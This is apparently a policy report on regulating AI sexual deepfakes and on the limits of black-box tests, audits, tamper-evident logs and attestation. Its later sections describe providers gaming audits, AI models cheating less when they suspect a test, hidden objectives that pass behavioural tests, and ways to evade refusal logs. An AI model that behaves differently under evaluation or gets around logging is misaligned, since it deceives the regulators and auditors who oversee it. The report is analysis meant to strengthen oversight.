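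The European Commission opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same speed, it would reach preliminary findings on Grok in the second half of 2028. But the Meta case shows that the Commission is still willing to accuse a large American company despite pressure from Washington. In July 2026, the Commission approved a plan from X for ending violations of the Digital Services Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the Grok case remained open.

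In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January (Common Sense Media, 2026) and later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in the spring that American and foreign regulators and law enforcement authorities were looking into claims that Grok had made sexualised images of minors. It warned that such inquiries could lead to loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past" (The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery*, 2026). Companies have to disclose even risks they do not expect to materialise, so the warning is weak evidence of how these cases will end.

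The federal government's response to Grok offers the clearest support for the enforcement view. Branch reports that federal agencies kept adopting Grok after the scandal with little public explanation, and that the Pentagon announced plans to run it on classified networks. Officials didn't need access to xAI's logs to learn what Grok had done, because the news had covered it prominently. Engadget notes that Apple and Google also left Grok in their app stores, although their policies prohibit nudification apps and they had removed smaller ones.

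Some of the remaining questions in the American dispute do depend on hidden facts. Robins-Early (2026) reports in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* that a survivor alleges Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images, while Musk has denied being aware that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images". Training data could help to settle her allegation and internal messages could help to test his denial, but prompting Grok can't settle either.

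Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) argues that governments had the political will to act, since major jurisdictions responded within days, but had no channel for acting together. Each authority's powers ended at its border, so xAI could restrict Grok country by country. The article proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. That would help with incidents that one country notices first. In January, though, every government concerned could see Grok's pictures on the same website at the same time. They lacked a shared power to make xAI change the product everywhere.

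### Websites that advertise what they do

Nudification websites pose almost none of these evidential problems, because their home pages advertise what they do. Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, checked the ten most popular of these sites on the afternoon of 2 December 2026, the day the European ban took effect. Nine were still online. The only one that appeared to be offline was governed by Estonian law, which suggests that the ban worked where a member state could easily act against the operator. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the European Union, according to NewsIreland.EU. Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement, commissioned the analysis, but anyone could check which sites were online by visiting them.

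One afternoon is too short to test a law, because authorities need time to identify an operator, hear its side and order a block. If most of the nine websites are still running in the summer of 2027, the survey will look like the first sign of failure. For now, it mainly shows that the law did not scare operators into leaving before the deadline.

One of those members of parliament, Lena Schilling, said, "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras." The comparison does not quite fit, because a speed camera supplies evidence that a driver broke the law, and these websites publish that evidence themselves. The missing step is finding the people who run the websites and collecting fines from them.

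Enforcement is difficult when a site's operator uses a false name and is based in another country. Authorities can still pressure the businesses the site depends on, such as payment processors, hosting companies, app stores and advertising networks. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. But resources are limited. Ireland's AI Office, which coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in the country where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, was only five months old when the ban took effect.

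Platforms do not always act on the obvious cases either. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes accounts on X that promoted nudification services, many with names that included words like "Nudify". AlgorithmWatch reported to X a post in which an account asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. X replied that the post did not violate its policies, even though AlgorithmWatch had just told it what the post was for.

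### Models that anyone can download

Some image models run on the user's own computer, so there is no provider to check when the harm happens. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run on a home computer with a good graphics card. The software came with a filter for sexual images, which users could switch off by changing a few lines of code. People can also train such a model further on photographs of one woman and share the altered version.

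When a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can get the white-box access that outside researchers usually lack. Researchers can examine the model, measure what it will produce and publish the results, but this doesn't stop someone from running it at home. There is also no central log of what that person makes. The only record may be on their own computer, and they can delete it.

Better verification could still help before release. An auditor might confirm that a developer had removed nude pictures from the training data, which makes a model harder to misuse. An audit that finds a fault after release comes too late.

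Courts can still punish the person who makes or keeps the pictures. Branch notes that on 27 January 2026 a court sentenced a man from Charlotte to 78 months in prison for child sexual abuse material on his computer, some of it AI-generated. But police can search only a few homes, and they usually need a reason to suspect someone before they search.

How much this limits the verification-first view depends on how much of the harm comes from downloaded models, and nobody has a good count of what people make in private. A rough comparison suggests that convenience matters a lot. Conger and colleagues cite figures showing that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. They estimate that Grok posted about forty times as many sexualised images of women in nine days. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because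 videos take more work than pictures and many of Grok's images were only bikini edits. Still, most of Grok's users in January would probably not have installed an image model and learned to use it. A regulator who could make the large services safe would prevent much of the casual abuse, even if determined abusers switched to running models on their own machines.

### Which links failed

The four cases broke down at different links between the injury and the sanction.

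| Link | Grok's account on X | Grok's app and website | Nudification websites | Downloaded models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule covers the harm | Yes, for illegal pictures that users share | Only partly in Britain; more fully in the EU since December | Yes, in the EU since December | Yes for users, seldom for anyone else |
| Someone establishes the facts | Pictures yes, safeguards no | Only by testing; private use unknown | Yes, from the home page | The model yes, its use no |
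| Someone traces the output | Yes | Usually, if someone finds the picture | To the site yes, to its owner often not | To a user, if at all |
| Someone judges the conduct | Still pending | Still pending | Simple, once an authority opens a case | Only the user's conduct |
| A sanction takes effect | Blocks in two countries; X changed the feature under pressure | Weaker changes | One site in ten offline | Occasional prosecutions |

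Missing facts are the main failure only in the column for Grok's app and website. Nobody outside the company could measure how much abuse occurred or check whether the January restrictions applied, and the company could announce an improvement on X while leaving its other products more permissive. Even in this case, Ofcom also lacked the legal power to investigate how the images were made.

The harm done through Grok's account on X was public knowledge within days. Authorities did not know how X and xAI had assessed the risk, which safeguards they had built, or when they learned that those safeguards had failed. Those gaps probably lengthened the investigations, but they do not explain why X could leave Grok out of its risk reports for years, or why authorities did not act on the warnings of 2024 and 2025 until there was a scandal.

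If xAI had kept perfect, tamper-evident records from the start and Ofcom could have read them on 5 January, Ofcom would have known within days how many requests Grok had received and refused, and might have reached a provisional decision by the spring. But the records would not have helped the women whose pictures spread in the first week of January. Ofcom would still have had no power over most pictures that the standalone app made in private, and the nine nudification websites would still have been online in December.

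Some of the missing facts were a result of weak enforcement. The Digital Services Act entitles qualifying researchers to public data from large platforms. In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch asked X for such data to build a system for detecting nudification tools. X refused with a stock paragraph it had sent to many other applicants, and did not answer the complaint that followed. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for denying researchers access to data, but by the end of that month Grok was generating undressed images of people on X.

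## What outsiders can learn by testing a system

In early 2026, reporters needed fewer than a hundred prompts to show that Grok's new restrictions were failing. If the restrictions had been working, it would have taken thousands of prompts to show that they worked.

Anyone with an account can run tests like these without the provider's permission, so much of what the public knows about AI systems comes from them. How much the tests can establish depends on how many requests testers send, where the requests come from, and whether the provider can tell them from ordinary use.

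### How many tests are enough

Suppose a tester sends an image generator a random sample of 3,000 user requests to undress real people, and the system refuses them all. By the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate for such requests is below 0.1 per cent.

That still allows up to 10,000 harmful pictures a day on a service that receives 10 million such requests a day. To bring the worst case down to ten a day, the tester would need 3 million trials with no harmful pictures. At one request every ten seconds, day and night, that would take almost a year, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

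The bound holds only if the tester reports every trial. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests on average will get through 3,000 requests without a failure about one time in twenty. A company that repeats the 3,000-request test 20 times therefore has roughly a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one run without failures, and it could publish only that one. A regulator who relies on a company's results needs to know how many runs there were.

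Checking a repair also takes many tests. Photomill, the imaginary image site whose filter missed 3 of every 100 nudification requests, might announce that it now misses 1. To have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, an inspector needs about 770 test requests from before the repair and 770 from after it. Few inspectors will have the earlier set, because nobody was testing the site before the complaint.

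### What testers do not think to try

Testers almost never have a random sample of real requests, because the provider keeps those requests to itself. They write their own prompts or take them from a public collection, so they learn how the system responds to prompts like those.

If 1,000 of a service's 10 million daily requests use a trick that circulates in a private chat group, and the trick produces an illegal picture 80 per cent of the time, the service makes 800 illegal pictures a day. A tester who never thinks of the trick will not find this failure, however many prompts she writes. Even a random sample of 3,000 requests would have only about a 21 per cent chance of including at least one of these failures.

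Skilled testers can instead overestimate how often a system misbehaves. Red-teamers look for a system's weak spots, so they may get it to misbehave far more often than ordinary users do. They can show that a weakness exists, but to estimate how many people it harms, they would also need to know how often users ask for such pictures, and the provider has that figure.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, took 160 harmful requests from AIRBench, a test collection based on government regulations and company policies. They generated 20 versions of each, changing details such as capital letters or the introductory sentence but not the request itself, and gave them to 11 language models. Another model judged which of the 35,200 answers were refusals. Most models' safety scores varied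 by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and one model's varied by 20. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, listed suicide methods in reply to one version of a question and refused to answer another.

The 11 models were small compared with the leading commercial systems, and chance probably accounts for some of the variation, since only about a quarter of the paired comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Still, a tester who uses a single wording could easily misjudge a refusal rate by several percentage points. That error is serious if a regulator has to tell a filter that misses 3 requests in 100 from one that misses 1, but it hardly matters when one system grants most requests and its competitors refuse them all, as happened with Grok.

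### A failure rate fixed in advance

The European ban on nudification systems does not state how often a filter may fail. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that, before any testing, a public authority set the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs for which the system must meet it. The developer would then test the system and receive a certificate only if the failure rate, after allowing for sampling error, was no higher than the limit. Anyone able to repeat the test could later show that the certificate was wrong.

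The model for this is aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians in camera images:

1. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
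2. The system gives each possible answer a confidence score. For every copy, the tester records the highest score that a wrong answer received.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester calculates how likely a wrong answer is to cross a set threshold.
4. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for error.

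The bell curve lets the tester estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in the sample. On networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values.

The margin for error is a bigger problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, under which halving the margin takes four times as many images. To certify a failure rate of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, a developer would need about two billion billion images. Certifying a rate of no more than 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would still take about 15,000 images, compared with 300 trials without a failure under the 3/*n* rule. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative and may prevent safe systems from being certified.

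The method suits content harms less well than braking. With language models, the scores often do not follow a bell curve when testers introduce typing errors, and the formal guarantee then fails. The method also uses confidence scores, which an ordinary account may not show, so it can require more than black-box access. Most importantly, the certificate covers random variation but not deliberate attacks. People who ask Photomill for a nude picture of a colleague will rephrase the request if it fails.

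Publishing a limit could still work without the rest of the method. If an authority announced that a filter may miss no more than 1 in 100 requests from a specified range, Photomill could not call its 3 per cent miss rate reasonable. But the authority would have to say publicly how many nude pictures of unwilling people it is prepared to accept, and few politicians would want to do that.

### Audits that the provider can see coming

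Japanese regulators looking for fraudulent advertisements searched Meta's public ad library for certain keywords and celebrities' names. Meta tracked the terms they used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that came up. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites this episode from a 2025 Reuters report. The search results were accurate, since the advertisements had been deleted, but the regulators could learn little from them about advertisements they had not searched for. Meta also avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

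Godinot and colleagues analyse a provider that falsifies its answers to an auditor. In their main example, the auditor tests fairness by checking whether a system gives favourable decisions to two groups at similar rates. Suppose a rule allows lenders a gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates, and one lender's system has a gap of 6. The auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each group. Each answer the lender changes moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so the lender can pass by changing two answers.

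To hide a gap larger than the permitted one, the provider must change at least (*d* − *t*) × *s* answers, where *d* is the true gap among the audited cases, *t* is the permitted gap and *s* is the size of the smaller group. If one group supplies only 40 of the 400 applications, changing a single answer is enough to hide a gap that is one percentage point above the permitted level.

The auditor can defend herself by including check queries whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she put the same questions to the public service. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* checks, her chance of catching at least one change is

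1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

where *q* is the probability that the provider cannot recognise a check. With two changed answers out of 400 and perfectly hidden checks (*q* = 1), 20 checks catch the provider about 10 per cent of the time, and 200 checks about 63 per cent. The formula treats the checks as independent draws. If all 200 were different questions, the figure would be about 75 per cent, but by then the auditor would know half the answers before she started.

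To remedy this, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the whole audit from the provider. The provider and the auditor agree on a larger set of cases, say 2,000. The provider answers all of them and hands over a cryptographic digest that would expose any later change to the answers. The auditor then picks 400 cases at random and fetches the answers using private information retrieval. She sends an encrypted request, the provider's computer applies it to the whole table of answers without decrypting it, and only she can read the reply. The provider never learns which answers she saw, and the other 1,600 remain hidden from her.

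A dishonest provider now has to falsify answers throughout the larger set. In one simulation using data on criminal defendants, a provider trying to hide half of its racial disparity had to change 156 answers instead of 39. With ten checks, the auditor's chance of catching it rose from 20 to 37 per cent. The method worked poorly when one group was very small. In a set of social media posts where the smallest language group made up 8 per cent, even 50 checks caught the provider less than 3 per cent of the time. These figures assume a cautious provider that changes enough answers to be fairly confident of passing. A provider willing to risk failing could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

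Fetching an answer from a one-gigabyte table takes only about an eighth of a second. The main limitation, which Godinot and colleagues state, is that the provider knows what is in the larger set. The provider can behave well on all 2,000 cases and badly on everything else, much as Meta cleaned up the searches it expected regulators to make.

Some content harms are easier to audit than fairness because the auditor can use known failures as checks. Using an ordinary account, she might find ten requests that each produce a nude picture 80 per cent of the time, then include them in the official audit the next day. The chance that the system would refuse all ten by luck is about one in ten million. If it does refuse them all, either the provider repaired the fault overnight or it is treating the auditor differently, and she can find out which by trying the requests again from the ordinary account.

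Inspectors can also test a system without announcing themselves, as Ofcom did when its researchers tested Grok from their own accounts and devices. The provider may still recognise them by their payment cards, network addresses or unusual requests. Large tests are particularly hard to disguise, because a well-run service would suspend an account that asked for nude pictures of real people long before it reached 3,000 requests.

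### Whether the tested system is the one people use

A provider can pass a test with a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. That version was tuned for conversation and came near the top, but the version that developers could download ranked far lower. Meta had disclosed that the entry was experimental, but many readers of the ranking did not notice.

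Outsiders can sometimes detect a substituted model by sending two services the same prompts many times and comparing the patterns in their answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this with 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of the model Meta had released. A service may have compressed the model to save money, so a difference does not prove deceit. But a safety test of the original model would not necessarily apply to the altered one.

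When a model is secret, outsiders have no original to compare the public service with, but an auditor can still compare it with the version the company gave her. A match shows only that the two behave alike for that account, in that country and on that day. X blocked some of Grok's functions only in certain countries, and the restrictions on its platform differed from those in Grok's app. Providers also change their systems without notice. As Godinot and colleagues point out, this happened during a study of Facebook and political polarisation in 2020. Levy and Perl would therefore require a new certificate after every material update. Attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which model ran on it, could in principle show that the public service runs the model that was tested.

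### Models that suspect a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

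Such suspicions matter to a regulator only if they change what the model does, as they apparently did in one case. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53). peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

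Anthropic looked for the same effect inside its models. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the internal readings linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much safer or less safe those choices made the model look.

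Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, which suggests that they were trying to pass a different test.

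All this research concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks, and it applies to some content harms better than others. A filter that looks for certain words in a prompt or bare skin in a picture cannot infer who sent the request, but a chatbot that reasons before it answers might. If a tester poses as a teenager and mentions suicide in neat, well-spelled sentences, the chatbot may answer more carefully than it would answer a real teenager. Testers could avoid this by replaying real conversations, but the provider holds those. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring of real use and simulations of deployment alongside fixed tests. An outsider with an ordinary account can run only the fixed tests.

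### What behaviour cannot show

Stanovsky and colleagues think benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) are unfit for regulation, however carefully people design them. Regulators treat benchmarks like crash tests for cars. Engineers understand the forces in a crash, so if a car withstands one at 100 kilometres an hour, they can infer that it will withstand one at 50. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model refuses one request and grants another, so a tester who sees a model refuse a blunt request for a dangerous recipe cannot infer that it will refuse a more polite one.

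That is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of questions, but random sampling also allows testers to generalise, even without a theory. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate the result of an election without knowing why people vote as they do. A regulator could likewise estimate how an AI system behaves from a random sample of real requests, although the estimate would hold only until users changed their habits or the provider changed the model. The argument is therefore much stronger against testers who have to invent their prompts than against a regulator who can draw them from the provider's logs.

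Stanovsky and colleagues' own proposal would do little about deepfakes. For high-risk uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, it would require a human to oversee the system and auditors to examine its real outputs. For lower-risk uses, which they say include image generation, it would require warnings and disclaimers for users. A warning on Photomill's website would be shown to the man who wants a nude picture of his former colleague, which would do little to protect the colleague.

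No amount of testing would answer the objection that Seth and Sankarapu raise about hidden objectives. A clean result supports a claim only if that result would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose an official thinks a filter is as likely to never fail as to fail once in 100 requests. A filter with a 1 per cent failure rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 random tests, so after 300 clean results the official should put the chance that the filter fails that often at about 5 per cent.

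A model with a hidden objective passes tests as reliably as a model without one, so even a million clean results would leave the official's estimate unchanged. To tell the two apart, she would need evidence from inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activations caught 95 to 99 per cent of its deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Independent evaluators normally lack the access to run such detectors.

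But Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims. Many claims about content harms are of that kind, though testing settles some better than others:

| Claim about a system | How far testing from outside can settle it |
|---|---|
| It undresses real people on request | Fully, with a few requests that use volunteers' photographs |
| Its filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 requests of a stated kind | Well, with about 300 clean random trials that the provider cannot recognise |
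| Its chatbot responds safely to talk of suicide, even in long conversations | Partly, but 300 conversations of 400 messages come to 120,000 messages |
| It does not make false accusations against people | Poorly, because every name and question needs its own test and its own fact-check |
| Nobody will find a way round its safeguards | Not at all, though one successful trick disproves the claim |
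| Its refusals come from a lasting safeguard and not a temporary block | Not at all on the day; repeated tests over months give some indication |

The claims in the table that are hardest to check are those a provider makes in its own defence, so a regulator with only a user account can catch the worst providers but cannot tell a good one from an average one. "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al.) is about audits of everything a model might do. An authority needs much less access if it only has to prove that a website turns photos of people into fake nudes.

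A provider that recognises the tester can make a bad filter pass the same tests as a good one, which makes an ordinary filter as hard to judge as a hidden objective. An inspector can make herself harder to recognise by using unannounced accounts or hidden queries, but she cannot hide a test from a model that treats every conversation as a possible test.

### When the test is a crime

Outsiders may not be able to test for the most serious content harm, child sexual abuse material, without breaking the law. British law makes it an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. A tester who gets an image generator to produce such an image may therefore commit this offence, even though she is trying to prevent it. American federal law offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. That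 might protect a person who comes across one by accident, but a tester running 3,000 trials could not rely on it, because she can't know beforehand how many will produce illegal images.

Testers can look for indirect evidence. If a model makes pornographic pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children, it can probably combine the two. But the provider may use a filter to block that combination, and the indirect test would not show whether the filter works.

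Companies that want to check their own safeguards face the same difficulty. In November 2025 the British government announced legislation to let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material. Authorised testers could also check safeguards against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government said it would bring together experts to work out how to keep the illegal images from leaking and how to protect the people who have to view them. In the European Union, any defence for testers depends on national law and may differ between member states.

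Tests that use photographs of adults carry fewer legal risks, but a tester in England and Wales needs the consent of the person pictured, because creating an intimate image without it is a crime there. Providers' terms of service also often forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and a company can close the account of a researcher who tries. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find.

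Such a promise binds only the company that makes it and gives no protection from prosecution. The British scheme gives that protection only to organisations that ministers approve. Journalists and campaigners produced most of the public evidence about Grok, and without that approval they could not lawfully test how easily it makes sexual pictures of children.

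## What logs and cryptographic proofs can show

When the authority opened its case against Photomill in May, it needed to know what a filter had done in March. Testing the site could not show this, and a log from March could do so only if the authority had reason to believe that Photomill had not edited it since. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how to build tamper-evident logs, in which anyone can detect a later change.

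### How a tamper-evident log works

The VeritasChain Standards Organization has designed such a log for AI systems. *The Grok Scandal Proves AI Needs Cryptographic Audit Trails* gives a sample entry with the time of an image request, the version of the content policy in force, a filter's score for the request (0.89 for sexual content) and the result, which was a block.

The entry contains a hash of the prompt instead of the prompt itself. A hash is a fixed-length string that a public formula computes from any text or file. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. The sample uses the formula SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

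Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. If Photomill alters entry 5,000, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 5,001. Correcting the copy changes the hash of entry 5,001, so Photomill would also have to correct entry 5,002 and every entry after it.

A computer can recalculate the whole chain quickly, so chaining stops only a careless forger. The system therefore signs every entry with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. This prevents outsiders from adding false entries and means Photomill can't deny writing its own. But Photomill holds the private key, so it can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

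To prevent that, Photomill has to give an outsider something it cannot take back. It hashes its entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root, which changes if any entry changes. Photomill sends the root to a timestamping service or writes it to a public blockchain, which VeritasChain calls external anchoring. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing a hash every week in the *New York Times* for the same purpose.

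The tree also lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the others. In a day's log of 10 million entries, 24 hashes are enough to connect any entry to the root, and they take up less than a kilobyte.

VeritasChain has three tiers, which anchor the log in real time, hourly or daily. The interval matters because a company can rewrite anything it has not yet anchored. If Photomill sends its root at midnight each day and the filter fails at nine in the morning, Photomill has fifteen hours to alter the record of the failure.

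### Intact entries can still be false

A company can falsify an anchored log only by making false entries at the time of the events. To claim falsely in May that its filter was running in March, Photomill would need to have made false entries in March, before it knew which picture would cause trouble. A company that merely neglected its filter will not have done this. It also cannot backdate a repair, because every entry records the policy version in force at the time.

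The article's promise to regulators of "Mathematical proof of what happened" is too strong, because the mathematics covers only what the company recorded. If the filter gave a nude picture a score of 0.12 and let it through, the log would preserve the wrong score. If the software recorded "BLOCKED" but delivered the picture anyway, every hash and signature would still be valid.

Matching a picture to its entry can also be difficult. The log contains the hash of the exact file that Photomill produced. Messaging apps usually compress pictures, which changes the hash, so the copy in the group chat would not match any entry. The authority would need the original file from the man who made it, or a looser "perceptual" hash, which survives compression but sometimes matches the wrong picture.

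### Pictures that never reach the log

A system can also produce a picture without logging it. Suppose 500 pictures are missing from Photomill's log, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance that somebody will check it against the log. The chance that all 500 escape notice is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so the risk that somebody finds at least one omission is about 99.3 per cent.

The assumptions fail when users want the illegal picture. Only someone who has the picture can look for it in the log, and the first person to have it is the user who requested it. A man who wanted a nude picture of a former colleague has no reason to check whether Photomill recorded it, and would probably prefer that it had not. If 490 of the 500 pictures stay with users like him, only ten can be checked, and the probability of discovery falls to just under 10 per cent. For child sexual abuse material,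 it may be close to zero, because a user who reported the gap would be confessing to a crime.

The checks may not be independent, either. If all 500 users belong to one private chat group, the police can discover omissions only by finding the group. If they have a 1 per cent chance of finding it, they have the same chance of discovering any omission.

Even if a victim or journalist finds a picture that is missing from the log, Photomill can say that another company's system made it. A complete log wouldn't include another company's pictures, so the authority must first trace the picture to Photomill in some other way.

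Inspectors can check the log themselves by sending unannounced requests and looking for them in it. If Photomill leaves out a random 1 per cent of requests, 500 of these test requests have the same 99.3 per cent chance of revealing a gap. A dishonest company, however, would leave out only the requests that produced illegal pictures. Inspectors can imitate some of those requests with a volunteer's photograph, but they usually cannot lawfully do so for child sexual abuse material.

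Omissions are easier to find in logs of chatbot conversations, because the user or the user's family often wants the record to be complete. The Raines found their son's conversations on his devices, so they could have compared them with OpenAI's log.

### Making refusals add up

VeritasChain later proposed a way to detect some omissions from the log itself. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, describes a system that records every request before any safety check begins. Afterwards it records exactly one result: an output, a refusal or an error. An auditor can then check that

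attempts = outputs + refusals + errors

The company signs each record and registers it with an outside "transparency service", which returns a receipt and never changes or deletes entries in its register. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a design for such services, called SCITT, in June 2026. An auditor still has to check the sum, because the services do not.

Imagine that Photomill receives 10,000 requests in a day and wants to hide 50 illegal pictures, or to make its filter look busier than it is:

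| | Honest log | 50 outputs removed | 50 requests never logged | 50 outputs recorded as errors | 1,000 invented refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Outputs | 9,700 | 9,650 | 9,650 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Refusals | 280 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 1,280 |
| Errors | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Does it add up? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The check catches a company that records a request and later regrets the result. Kamimura acknowledges that it cannot detect a system that bypasses the log or a company that colludes with the transparency service, so a company that plans ahead can evade it. A recorded refusal shows only that the company claimed to refuse at a certain time. The mismatch in the second column can also be innocent, because requests awaiting human review have no result yet.

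The invented refusals are a problem for the main purpose of VeritasChain's proposal, which was to make statements such as "we blocked millions of harmful requests" checkable. A company can write a script that sends harmful requests to its own system, and the log would accurately record a million refusals. An auditor might notice that the requests came from a few accounts, but the field that identifies the account is optional.

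So is the hash of the finished picture. If Photomill leaves it out, an authority that holds the picture has nothing to look up.

An earlier version by Kamimura added a "Refusal Receipt" for users. That version also provided for appeals, so the receipt could help someone whose harmless request was refused. Someone who asked for child sexual abuse material would probably not want proof of the request.

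### Signed statements from secure hardware

Kamimura suggests secure hardware as a remedy for unlogged requests. Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the software in the enclave and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. Anyone can then compare the hash in this signed statement, called an attestation, with the hash of a published program.

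Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to test a model that its provider wants to keep secret, with questions that the auditor wants to keep secret:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the program that will run them.
2. An enclave starts from a public program and attests to it.
3. The provider sends the enclave its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's files.
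4. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
5. When members of the public later use the model, an enclave checks that its hash is the same and attaches an attestation to every answer.

The last step addresses a weakness of ordinary testing, which is that the provider may release a different model from the one it submitted. It also protects providers that accidentally mix up versions.

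The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. At the paper's prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for the GPU, the prototype cost about 48 times as much.

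Testing a chatbot in 300 conversations of 400 messages each would require it to generate about 6 million tokens, if it writes half the messages and each is 100 tokens long. This would take 38 days and cost about $350 on the prototype, compared with eight hours and $7 on the GPU. A regulator could afford $350 and could split the work across several machines. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer GPUs with their own enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

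A more awkward limitation is that the method lets a provider test a compressed model and release the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent for the full model. They produced toxic answers at similar rates (2.4 and 2.6 per cent), but nothing guarantees that two versions will refuse the same requests.

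An attested program could also keep the log and release a picture only after recording the request, so that every picture it released would be logged. But Photomill would still have a copy of its model and could run it on an ordinary server. An attestation can show that a picture came from the audited system, but not that the company has no other system. A bank that rents a chatbot can reject answers that arrive without an attestation, but the man who wants a nude picture of his former colleague will accept one without it.

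### Checking a few steps of a long computation

Running everything inside an enclave is slow, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking only samples. The provider trains and runs its model on ordinary GPUs at nearly full speed, saving intermediate results and giving the client their hashes. The client then picks blocks of the computation at random, and an enclave recalculates them.

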